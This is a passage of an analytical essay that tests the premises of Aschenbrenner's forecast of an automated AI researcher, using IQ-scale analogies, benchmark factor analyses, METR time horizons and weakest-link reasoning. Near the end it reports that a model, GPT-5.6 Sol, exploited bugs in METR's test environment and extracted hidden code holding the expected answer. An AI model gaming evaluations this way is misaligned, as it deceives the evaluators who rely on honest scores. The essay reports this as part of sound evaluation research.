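Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, built ten browser tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard IQ test for ages 6 to 16, and converted the results using age norms. To find out whether an AI tutor could act its pupil's age, they told each agent to behave like a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16. GPT-5.4 hardly changed in response, earning 53 per cent of the available points when told to be seven and 52 per cent when told to be sixteen. Its scores are therefore a rough guide to what it could do without imitating a child.

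The table puts GPT-5.4's results on the IQ scale, where 100 is the average for children of the age in the first column.

| Age it was told to be | Overall | Verbal | Working memory | Visual and abstract reasoning | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 131 | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 |
| 10 | 120 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
| 13 | 102 | 144 | 171 | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 103 | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 |

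The overall scores fall as the comparison group gets older, as they should with age norms. Nearly the same performance earns 131 against seven-year-olds and 103 against sixteen-year-olds, which puts GPT-5.4's mental age at about sixteen. GPT-4, a much weaker model that OpenAI released three years earlier, had a mental age of twenty on CogLM's scale. It is much more likely that the two tests measure different things than that GPT-5.4 is less able than GPT-4.

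The overall figure means little because GPT-5.4's scores in the other columns vary so widely. It scored two standard deviations below the average seven-year-old in visual and abstract reasoning, and more than four above the average sixteen-year-old in working memory. It made no mistakes on the working-memory tasks, which involve repeating and rearranging strings of digits and letters. A sixteen-year-old with an IQ of 103 almost never has such uneven scores.

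These figures need some caution, because the norms come from children who took a different test, with an examiner and other questions. Some of the low visual scores may reflect trouble operating a web page, though Shen and colleagues numbered the blocks on screen to reduce that. As in the original test, a task ends after a set number of consecutive failures, because a child who fails several items in a row will almost certainly fail the harder ones that follow. If the "hard" items are easier for a model than the "easy" ones, it loses points under this rule that it could have earned.

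### The argument from uneven profiles

In *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (May 2025), Expertium, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, concluded from profiles like these that no one-dimensional scale could hold both people and AI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269, yet it could write computer programs and use dozens of languages. Expertium could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities.

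Expertium had to add a correction because Gemini had already finished the Pokémon game that the post said was beyond it. One commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 model managed the 269 words. Another, Roger Dearnaley, thought the word count was an unfair test anyway, because a model produces tokens and has to memorise which ones begin a new word. Raphael Roche mentioned savants, who have an extraordinary talent in one area and severe difficulties in others, as a sign that human abilities can also be very uneven.

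The argument does not need those examples, though. Test designers often use a formula in which the chance that someone gets a question right depends on one number for the person and two for the question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a, which is positive, is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. If one person has a higher θ than another, the formula gives that person a better chance on every question. Two test-takers on a single scale should therefore rank in the same order on every test, apart from luck.

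People have beaten models on some tests and lost to them on others, both by wide margins. In 2024 the average person beat the best model on the ARC puzzles, while GPT-4 beat scientists from outside the relevant field on GPQA. No pair of values for θ can produce both results. This reversal disappeared once o3 caught up on ARC, but GPT-5.4's scores on the child-like tests show a new one. Reversals also occur between two people, for instance when a chemist and a lawyer take each other's exams. Psychologists accept this and treat *g* as one influence among several. Among people, reversals mostly follow training and interests, and *g* still predicts a good deal. The 115-point gap between GPT-5.4's working memory and its visual reasoning is far larger than such differences in people.

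*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, assumes that a model may be much stronger in some areas than in others. It scores models in ten equally weighted areas against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-5's 57 per cent is therefore the share of a checklist it completed, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 resembles a person who is 57 per cent of the way through an education. A high total can also hide a severe weakness. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90 per cent, but an adult who couldn't form new memories would be severely disabled and couldn't hold a research job.

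This approach reports what a model can do in each area tested, without the predictions about untested areas that made school levels attractive. That makes it a better description, but it gives Aschenbrenner no next level to predict. Its top standard is also an educated adult, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that a model could do an expert's research.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

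Defenders of a single scale can cite a finding much like Spearman's. Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test for AI, usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as maths and coding (0.68), as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

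Factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find *g*, also finds one dominant factor in language models' test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that this factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores on twelve tests. The share was 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90 per cent in Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on a core set of five benchmarks. Among 77 openly available models, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) identifies a main component close to an average of all the tests, followed by smaller ones for reasoning and programming.

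In people, *g* typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests, so by this measure models are more one-dimensional than people. These figures are evidence against the view that uneven profiles make the idea of general ability useless for models.

The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It suggests that AI and people may need different tests, just as children and adults do. The high figures may also partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75 per cent figure both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

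The larger difficulty is that the common factor among models mostly reflects differences in scale, much as a common factor among children of different ages would mostly reflect age. If a school tested every pupil from age four to seventeen on vocabulary, sprinting and shoe size, all three would correlate strongly because they all increase with age. Within a single class of ten-year-olds, vocabulary and sprinting would have little to do with each other. Psychologists look for *g* among people of about the same age, whose brains are similar in size. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that natural variation in people's brain size amounts to less than a twofold difference in the number of neurons, while models differ in scale by several orders of magnitude.

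Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. The models in METR's data on task length range from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Among models from a short period, rankings may differ much more from one benchmark to another.

A defender could accept all this and reply that mental age measures growing up. That is fair, and it makes the models' factor more relevant to premise 1 than *g* is. But the reply works only if models and children grow along the same path, and a strong correlation within each group can't establish that, as the following invented scores show.

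| Test-taker | Factual knowledge | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Child of ten | 20 | 60 |
| Child of fourteen | 30 | 75 |
| Adult | 40 | 90 |
| Older model | 50 | 10 |
| Newer model | 70 | 30 |
| Newest model | 90 | 50 |

The knowledge and puzzle scores rise together perfectly among the people and among the models, so a factor analysis of either group would find a single factor that explains all the variation in scores. Yet the newer model knows more than the adult and is worse at puzzles than the ten-year-old, so it has no equivalent human age. A researcher with a little data on each group could easily report a general factor in both and wrongly conclude that they share it.

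### One underlying ability, or many that developers train

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers another reason why scores might rise together. It examines the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The main component accounts for about half the variation, and the benchmarks with the largest weights in it all have weights of the same sign. The article describes two ways this could happen. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

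Models with a high score on the weaker second component are good at tasks that require acting over many steps, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and maths. The top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. That spending isn't conclusive either, since training on one kind of task may still improve others.

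Children's vocabulary and puzzle scores go together even though no company selects for both. If the contingent account is right, a model's general score predicts its performance on the kinds of task that developers have worked on, and predicts its performance on other tasks much less well. This would weaken Aschenbrenner's argument. A rise as large as the first jump would still come, but it would be concentrated where developers had good training data and ways to check answers. A high score on existing benchmarks would then be weak evidence of research judgement, the skill of choosing questions and telling which results to trust, unless developers had found a way to train that too.

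In the deep world his inference would be much safer, because whatever raised the other abilities would probably raise judgement too. Early language models somewhat fit this picture, since training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks. The truth may be in between, with some abilities improving together and others needing separate work. Factor analysis of benchmark scores can't settle the question. A better test would measure an ability developers haven't trained for and check whether it follows the general factor, but Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what companies have put in the training data.

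### Effective compute as an IQ scale

Some defenders go further and treat the logarithm of effective compute as something close to IQ. IQ test designers model a person's chance of answering a question correctly as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability, typically from about 10 per cent to 90 per cent over some 50 IQ points. Benchmark scores follow a similar curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and most go from low to nearly perfect within 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. Matching the two curves gives roughly 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

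A shared scale would let us translate Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude into differences in human ability, but there is little evidence for one. Scores with a floor and a ceiling tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against almost anything that improves them, so the matching shape is weak evidence. The rate depends on assuming that the distance a model covers on a typical benchmark equals the distance between a person who usually fails an IQ question and one who usually passes it. Nobody can check that without a scale that already includes both people and models.

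This IQ scale also doesn't fit the school-age ladder. At 50 points per order of magnitude, the 4.5 to 6 orders between GPT-2 and GPT-4 equal 225 to 300 IQ points. If GPT-4 had an IQ of 110, GPT-2's would be below minus 100. Five more orders would take the next model to 360, far above every PhD, and it would pass them all early in the jump. Even at 25 points per order, it would reach 235. So a defender who takes this scale seriously shouldn't describe the second jump as a step from high school to graduate school. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the spacing on scales such as IQ and Epoch AI's index comes from the assumptions behind them, which matters when people extrapolate them into the future.

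### When one dimension is enough

A simpler defence is that treating ability as one-dimensional is a harmless simplification. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes this case with a parody paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine could be larger than a person, because size might mean height, weight or volume, and people differ on all of these. But people can see that a lorry is larger than a person without a theory of largeness. The article proposes defining AGI as the point at which people can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than they are.

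One of Expertium's commenters argued that if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, a single line describes the whole period reasonably well, though it describes the middle years badly.

Both defences depend on comparisons in which one side is at least as good at everything. The lorry exceeds the person on every measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. GPT-4 is at least as good as GPT-2 at nearly everything, so "GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-2" needs no common scale. Neither would a claim that some future system exceeds people in every respect. "GPT-4 is about as capable as a smart high-schooler" does need one, because each is far better than the other at many things. So does the claim that the next model will be like a PhD. Premises 1 and 4 therefore fall in the middle of the episode, where the defenders concede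 that a single line works badly.

Premise 4 can be restated without the scale, as the claim that a model as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2 will match a good researcher in every ability that research requires. This claim is clear and may be true, but the labels no longer support it. It needs evidence for each ability separately, and gains in knowledge or maths can't make up for a part of the job that a model does badly. GPT-5's long-term memory, for example, stayed weak while the total rose.

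The restated premise doesn't require a model to match people at everything. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* gives the example of chimpanzees, which may be smarter than people in a few specific ways, though people have still managed to irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon. A model can also make up for a weakness, as a forgetful person does with a notebook. A reader of the article thought that even very capable systems would keep some odd weaknesses but would learn to avoid tasks they do badly, much as people turn on the light in a dark room. That would help a system that can choose its tasks. An automated AI researcher, as Aschenbrenner defines it, has to do the whole job, so it could avoid a weakness only if it found another way to do the same work.

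## Why the same past progress fits several different endpoints

Without the school labels, premise 4 requires the next model to be as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2. Suppose premises 2 and 3 hold, so that effective compute rises by another five orders of magnitude and keeps bringing the same return. The meaning of "as far above" still depends on the scale used to measure the distance.

### Equal steps need an interval scale

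On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't work this way, because a pupil may get from 4 out of 10 to 6 with a week of revision and then need a year to get from 8 to 10. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better.

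Aschenbrenner's phrase about covering the same gap "once more" makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal differences in score represent equal amounts of progress. If GPT-2 scores x₂ and GPT-4 scores x₄, a second jump of the same size ends at 2x₄ − x₂. If we relabel the scores with an increasing function f, the second jump ends at the score y for which f(y) = 2f(x₄) − f(x₂). Changing the units, as in going from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't move the endpoint, but other relabellings generally do, as these invented scores show.

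| Scale | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | End of an equal second jump | That endpoint as an original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Square of the score | 100 | 400 | 700 | 26.5 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 40 |

If a competent researcher would score 35 on the original scale, the second jump reaches that level only when measured on the logarithmic scale. We can't determine the right scale from records of which model beat which, because all three scales rank the models in the same order.

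Real measures of AI disagree in the same way. Many people felt that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On an early version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, it was possibly twice as large. If ability were proportional to the length of task a model can complete, the step to GPT-5 would be about thirty times as large, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

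Even without a scale for measuring capability, people can rank improvements of very different sizes. GPT-2 to GPT-4 was clearly a bigger improvement than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a second jump that large would surely be big too. But premise 4 requires the second jump to end above the level of a good researcher, and knowing only that it would be big doesn't establish that.

Premise 3, that equal growth in compute produces an equal step in ability, doesn't solve the problem. It can't be true of all three scales in the table, because an equal step on one is an unequal step on the other two. A defender could make it true by definition, by measuring ability as the logarithm of effective compute. A second jump of five orders of magnitude would then have a definite length, but nobody has measured where an AI researcher stands on that scale.

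### The second jump on METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit than most measures of AI because it is a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The paper uses 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. Picking the shell script from a list of four files takes a person about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on graphics chips takes eight hours.

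METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had each model attempt each task about eight times. For every model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for its chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The formula is essentially the one that designers of ability tests use, with the logarithm of human working time in place of a question's difficulty.

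GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-measured 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks and put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, which is 105 times as long. Another factor of 105 gives about six hours, less than one working day. On the age scale, at three years of childhood per calendar year, the same second jump ends near age thirty, when many researchers have a doctorate. The remote worker Aschenbrenner describes would finish projects of several weeks. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from GPT-4 requires a factor of about 2,900, or 1.7 jumps of the first size.

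There are two ways to extrapolate even this one measure, by adding the same number of seconds again or by multiplying by the same factor. The horizon grew by 208 seconds between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and another 208 seconds would take it to seven minutes. There are good reasons to prefer the factor. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, so its logarithm rose along a fairly straight line. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests an explanation from the study of human test-takers. The time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so equal gains in ability would multiply that time by equal factors. Treating minutes as ability also leads to odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719, so a single version upgrade would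 count as more progress than all earlier AI development combined.

So six hours is the fairer reading, and the straight line is a reason to expect it. But we can't tell from the line which jobs a model with a six-hour horizon can do.

The six-hour figure is also fragile because GPT-4's horizon enters the calculation twice, as the end of the first jump and the start of the second. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, which moves the endpoint to 14.6 hours. METR's confidence interval for the newer estimate runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, which would put the endpoint between 1.3 and 24 hours. METR measured GPT-2 only on the older set, so the factor of 105 compares horizons measured on different sets of tasks.

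Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed a time horizon of six hours in early 2026. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes, or 7 hours and 11 minutes after excluding tasks whose contents are public. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimate by up to 35 per cent. The recorded human times are also noisy, and correcting for that might lower it by between 0 and 60 per cent, so the true value could be below six hours.

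Near the limit of what METR could test at the time, the estimated horizon can also fall when a model does better. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including some it had failed, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula allows only one shape of curve, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and raise the estimated horizon.

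Whatever the exact figure, Opus 4.6 was not an automated AI researcher. Neither were later models, judging by METR's tests of November 2026, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. A model can therefore reach 105 times GPT-4's level on the measure with the clearest trend and still lack the ability described in premise 4.

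A defender could say that METR's scale is the wrong measure. *Think Fast* (2026) instead measures time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-2 is below 0.01 minutes and GPT-4 is at 0.89, a factor of at least 89, so an equal second jump would end at 79 minutes or more. GPT-5.5 reached about 3 minutes in 2026. By that central estimate, it had covered at most about a quarter of the second jump on a logarithmic scale, in the same year that Opus 4.6 had apparently completed it on METR's scale. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.8 to 62 minutes, partly because recent models do well on some tasks that are slow for people, such as reading and judging a long record of another AI's actions. The two scales differ mainly in whether they let models use step-by-step reasoning and tools, and a forecaster has to decide which is closer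 to a researcher's ability before using either to estimate an endpoint.

### The weakest-link model

There is a way to think about the endpoint that avoids a single scale of ability. Suppose a job needs n skills, and that skill i arrives once effective compute reaches some level E_i. If the job needs all of them, then nobody can automate the whole job until the last skill arrives:

E_job = max(E₁, E₂, …, E_n)

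The following numbers are invented. They are orders of magnitude of effective compute above GPT-2, so GPT-4 is at 5 and an equal second jump ends at 10.

| Skill | Arrives in world A | Arrives in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs to order | 4 | 4 |
| Carrying out an experiment that takes weeks | 8 | 8 |
| Judging which experiments are worth running | 9.5 | 14 |
| The whole job | 9.5 | 14 |

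In both worlds GPT-4 can write short programs and do neither of the other things. Compute, benchmark scores and the school-age comparison could all be identical up to that point, so an observer in 2023 couldn't tell which world they were in. The worlds still look alike at 9, when a model can run long experiments that a person has chosen. At 10, world A has an automated researcher and world B has an excellent assistant. Premises 2 and 3 are true in both worlds, but premise 4 is true only in A.

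A total score hides the difference. In world B the assistant has two of the three skills, so its score is 67 per cent, double GPT-4's. Extending that trend would put the third skill at 12, which is 2 orders of magnitude too early. The school-age comparison has the same weakness, because a school level is roughly an average, while the job depends on the weakest skill.

The slowest skills are also likely to be the ones with the least data. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and coding. It is much harder to use for skills such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America reports that METR found this pattern in its November 2026 update. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. They were worse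 than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

This supports the weakest-link model, but not strongly, because it comes from a few tasks and a count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get steadily better. A model one order of magnitude short of the last skill and a model five short could both score zero.

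The model itself would be wrong, or at least much less important, if one skill could stand in for another. A researcher with poor judgement and unlimited assistants might try every idea and keep what works. The job would then require only the easiest of several routes, each with its own weakest link. If in world B an AI model at 11 could run so many experiments that choosing them well hardly mattered, the whole job could be automated at 11 instead of 14. In the first chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites a clear case of one input replacing another. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for 1 order less during training. But a game of Hex ends with a clear winner, whereas someone still has to judge which experimental results to trust, and each experiment on a large model uses a great deal of computing.

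Abilities may also arrive close together. If one underlying ability drives performance on everything, the numbers in the table would be similar and world B would be unlikely. This is the "deep" world described in Epoch AI's article on benchmark scores, and the evidence wasn't enough to tell whether we live in it. A skill may also have no fixed level, since developers can train for it specifically once they find a way to grade it. The last skill could arrive sooner as a result, or it could require an invention that no amount of compute can supply. Long-term memory, which models lack, has looked more like the second case so far.

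Another objection accepts the weakest-link model but holds that the wait will be short. In world B the second jump leaves 4 orders of magnitude to go. At Aschenbrenner's pace of about 1.25 a year, that takes a little over three years, or about a year and a half if the models already speed up AI research enough to double the pace. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), METR investigators found in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3) and observed no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This is the best evidence so far against a long wait in world B, but outsiders can't check whether the research still depends on something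 only people do, which is the question that matters most for the weakest-link model.

### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to fix the endpoint without comparing models to people of any age. They set out their method in *The Direct Approach*, which Epoch AI published in 2023. It starts from the thing that training directly improves, the prediction of the next token. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss, and scaling laws describe how it falls as training computation grows. The argument then goes as follows:

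1. Some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of human writing, and no model can remove it. The rest measures how far the model's sense of likely text differs from the text people really write. Call this remainder D.
2. Imagine a perfect judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. If a person wrote it, each token gives the judge evidence worth D on average. A judge who starts undecided needs about 2.2/D tokens to be 90 per cent sure, since 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2.
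3. As compute grows, D shrinks, and the judge needs longer and longer texts. Eventually the judge can't reliably recognise the model from a whole scientific paper.
4. A model that can produce such papers can do the intellectual work that goes into them. The compute that makes D small enough is therefore sufficient to automate that work.
5. Real readers are far worse than a perfect judge, so a model could satisfy them with a larger D. The method allows for this with a slowdown factor, the number of times more text a human judge needs.

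This argument is better than the school-age comparison because D has a true zero and means the same thing for every model, and because step 4 gives an explicit reason why a particular value should matter. The argument also gives an upper limit on the compute needed, since someone might automate research with much less by training a model to do research, even if it never imitated human writing perfectly.

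The trouble is in the size of the answer. Suppose, with invented but not outlandish numbers, that D is 0.1 for a model at GPT-4's level, that each tenfold increase in effective compute divides D by 1.4, and that a paper has 10,000 tokens. A perfect judge recognises that model after 22 tokens, and the requirement then depends on the slowdown factor in this way:

| Slowdown factor | Tokens a judge needs now | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
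|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 22 | 18 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 4,400 | 2.4 |

A second jump of five orders of magnitude falls short of the endpoint with a factor of 50 and overshoots it with a factor of 200. Researchers could measure how well people spot machine-written text, but the relevant judge is a specialist looking for errors in reasoning, who may notice different things from a reader looking for odd phrases. The length of the project's record matters just as much, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens adds almost 7 orders of magnitude to every row.

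Step 4 has its own weakness, because D is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a paper are easy to predict, and the ones that carry a discovery may be a tiny fraction. A model could reduce D a lot by getting better at ordinary prose, but very little by learning to find the step that makes a proof work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction error with reaction time in people. Researchers can measure both precisely, and both are related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

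### How long a horizon a researcher needs

Many forecasters choose a threshold and extend an existing trend to estimate when it will be reached. Kwa and colleagues chose a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. One reason came from Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at tasks they have a month to do would exceed people at writing large programs, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They also noted that new employees begin to finish onboarding after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to pick up company knowledge as a new hire does.

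Their central estimate for when AI would reach month-long software tasks was mid-2029, with an even chance of reaching them by some time in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. They noted that the estimate covered only software tasks, and that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from the gap between their tasks and real work.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses much longer thresholds. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, its forecasters extrapolate the time horizon at 80 per cent success, which is several times shorter than the one at 50 per cent, to somewhere between about 3 and 125 years. In April 2026 the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his own requirement for an automated coder, a system that can take over a company's programming, from three years to one. The table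 converts each threshold into jumps as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and counting 2,000 working hours to a year. It uses the 50 per cent horizon throughout, so it understates the distance for the AI Futures figures.

| Threshold | Factor above GPT-4 | Jumps of the first size |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2,900 | 1.7 |
| One year | 34,000 | 2.2 |
| Three years | 103,000 | 2.5 |
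| 125 years | 4.3 million | 3.3 |

None of these thresholds is within one jump. The disagreement matters less for dates than the spread suggests, because 125 years is about 42 times as long as three years, and a horizon that doubles every four months grows that much in under two years. At the same pace, Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one moves the date by about six months. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about the threshold and only slightly wrong about the year, as long as the doubling continues at that rate until the threshold is reached. That is a good defence of the forecasts, but it relies on extending the trend a long way, through horizons that are very hard to test. The 228 tasks that METR used in early 2026 went up to about 30 hours, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. In November, METR added tasks that it estimates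 would take people far longer, Newsroom America reports.

The thresholds run to years because a model's horizon on the benchmark overstates the length of real work it can do. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who knew the code. Models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. A month's work for a contractor could therefore be one to four days' work for an insider, and the same model could have a horizon of a month or a few days depending on whose time METR recorded. AI research is done by insiders, who know the code and the history of the project. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, those without clear feedback or where the agent had to look for information, though models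 improved on them at a similar rate.

Human completion time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that people quickly solve some spatial puzzles that models fail, and take a very long time over some tasks that models finish quickly, so human time can't account for every improvement in AI. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, using less detailed data. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer.

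Forecasters could use records of actual work instead of benchmarks. Naam does this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using new data from OpenAI and Google, and concludes that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the long thresholds partly corrected for tests that are too tidy, but perhaps not by enough. However, his data and the benchmarks measure different things, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may give models only those they expect them to finish.

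*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to the method in general and includes Aschenbrenner's essay among its examples. Extending a trend on its own terms is reasonable, but only the threshold connects the trend with anything people care about, and a more precise trend is no evidence for the threshold. Kokotajlo's revision was probably sensible, since he had seen two more years of models than Aschenbrenner had in 2024. But it changed the requirement by a factor of three, and nobody could directly test what a one-year or three-year horizon allows.

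### When the threshold is unknown

Defenders can accept almost all of this and still think an automated researcher is likely soon. Their best argument, from Aschenbrenner's addendum, is that we don't know how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute are needed, but we are moving through them unusually fast this decade.

Situational Awareness projects about 5 orders of magnitude of progress in four years and more than 10 over the 2020s. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best. Situational Awareness also argues that this pace can't last. Spending on a single training cluster can rise to $100 billion or $1 trillion, but hardly further, because it would then be a noticeable share of the economy. Chip makers can specialise their products for AI only once, and the number of talented people who can move into AI research is limited.

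Suppose someone is sure that the threshold lies somewhere in the 20 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and considers every part of that range equally likely. A second jump of 5 orders of magnitude then has a 25 per cent chance of crossing it. Over four years, that is about 6 per cent a year, compared with 0.5 to 0.75 per cent a year at the pace of Moore's law. So uncertainty about the threshold isn't a reason to dismiss short timelines, and critics who show only that premise 4 is unproven haven't shown that it is improbable.

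But the 25 per cent figure depends on the assumed range of 20 orders of magnitude. A range of 10 orders would make it 50 per cent, and a range of 40 would make it 12.5. The low end of Aschenbrenner's forecast, 3 orders, gives 15 per cent with the original range. The probability also doesn't have to be spread evenly across the range. Models already do much of a researcher's work, which is a reason to put more of the probability on the nearer orders of magnitude, and someone who does so could reasonably arrive at well over half.

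The weakest-link model favours the opposite conclusion. If the job needs three skills, each with its own unknown threshold somewhere in the 20 orders, the chance of reaching all three within 5 orders is still 25 per cent if the thresholds always coincide, but only 1.6 per cent (0.25 cubed) if they are independent. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, depending on how closely the abilities improve together. The addendum also assumes that more compute will produce the missing skills. If one of them needs a new method, as long-term memory may, scaling compute quickly helps only to the extent that it speeds up the search for that method.

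In the addendum, Aschenbrenner writes that people can reasonably disagree about the median date for AGI, but that the single most likely year should fall later this decade. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely year can still have a low probability. In the example with 20 orders, each year of the second jump has a 6 per cent chance, which is still higher than the chance for any year after the slowdown. A one-in-four chance that the threshold falls inside the jump is enough to support his phrase "strikingly plausible", but far too low to support his statement that "we are on course".

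## From expert-level answers to a remote worker

If the second jump ends at expert level, a company could put any professional question to a model and get an answer as good as a specialist's. It would still need somebody to ask the questions, supply the background and use the answers. Premise 5 is that unhobbling removes this need. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and work alone on a big project for weeks.

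He expected unhobbling to let models work on long tasks, learn about a company, and use a computer. Developers have made far more progress on long tasks than on learning about a company. He expected computer use to be the easiest of the three, but it has turned out to be two problems, one of which is mostly solved.

### Learning the company

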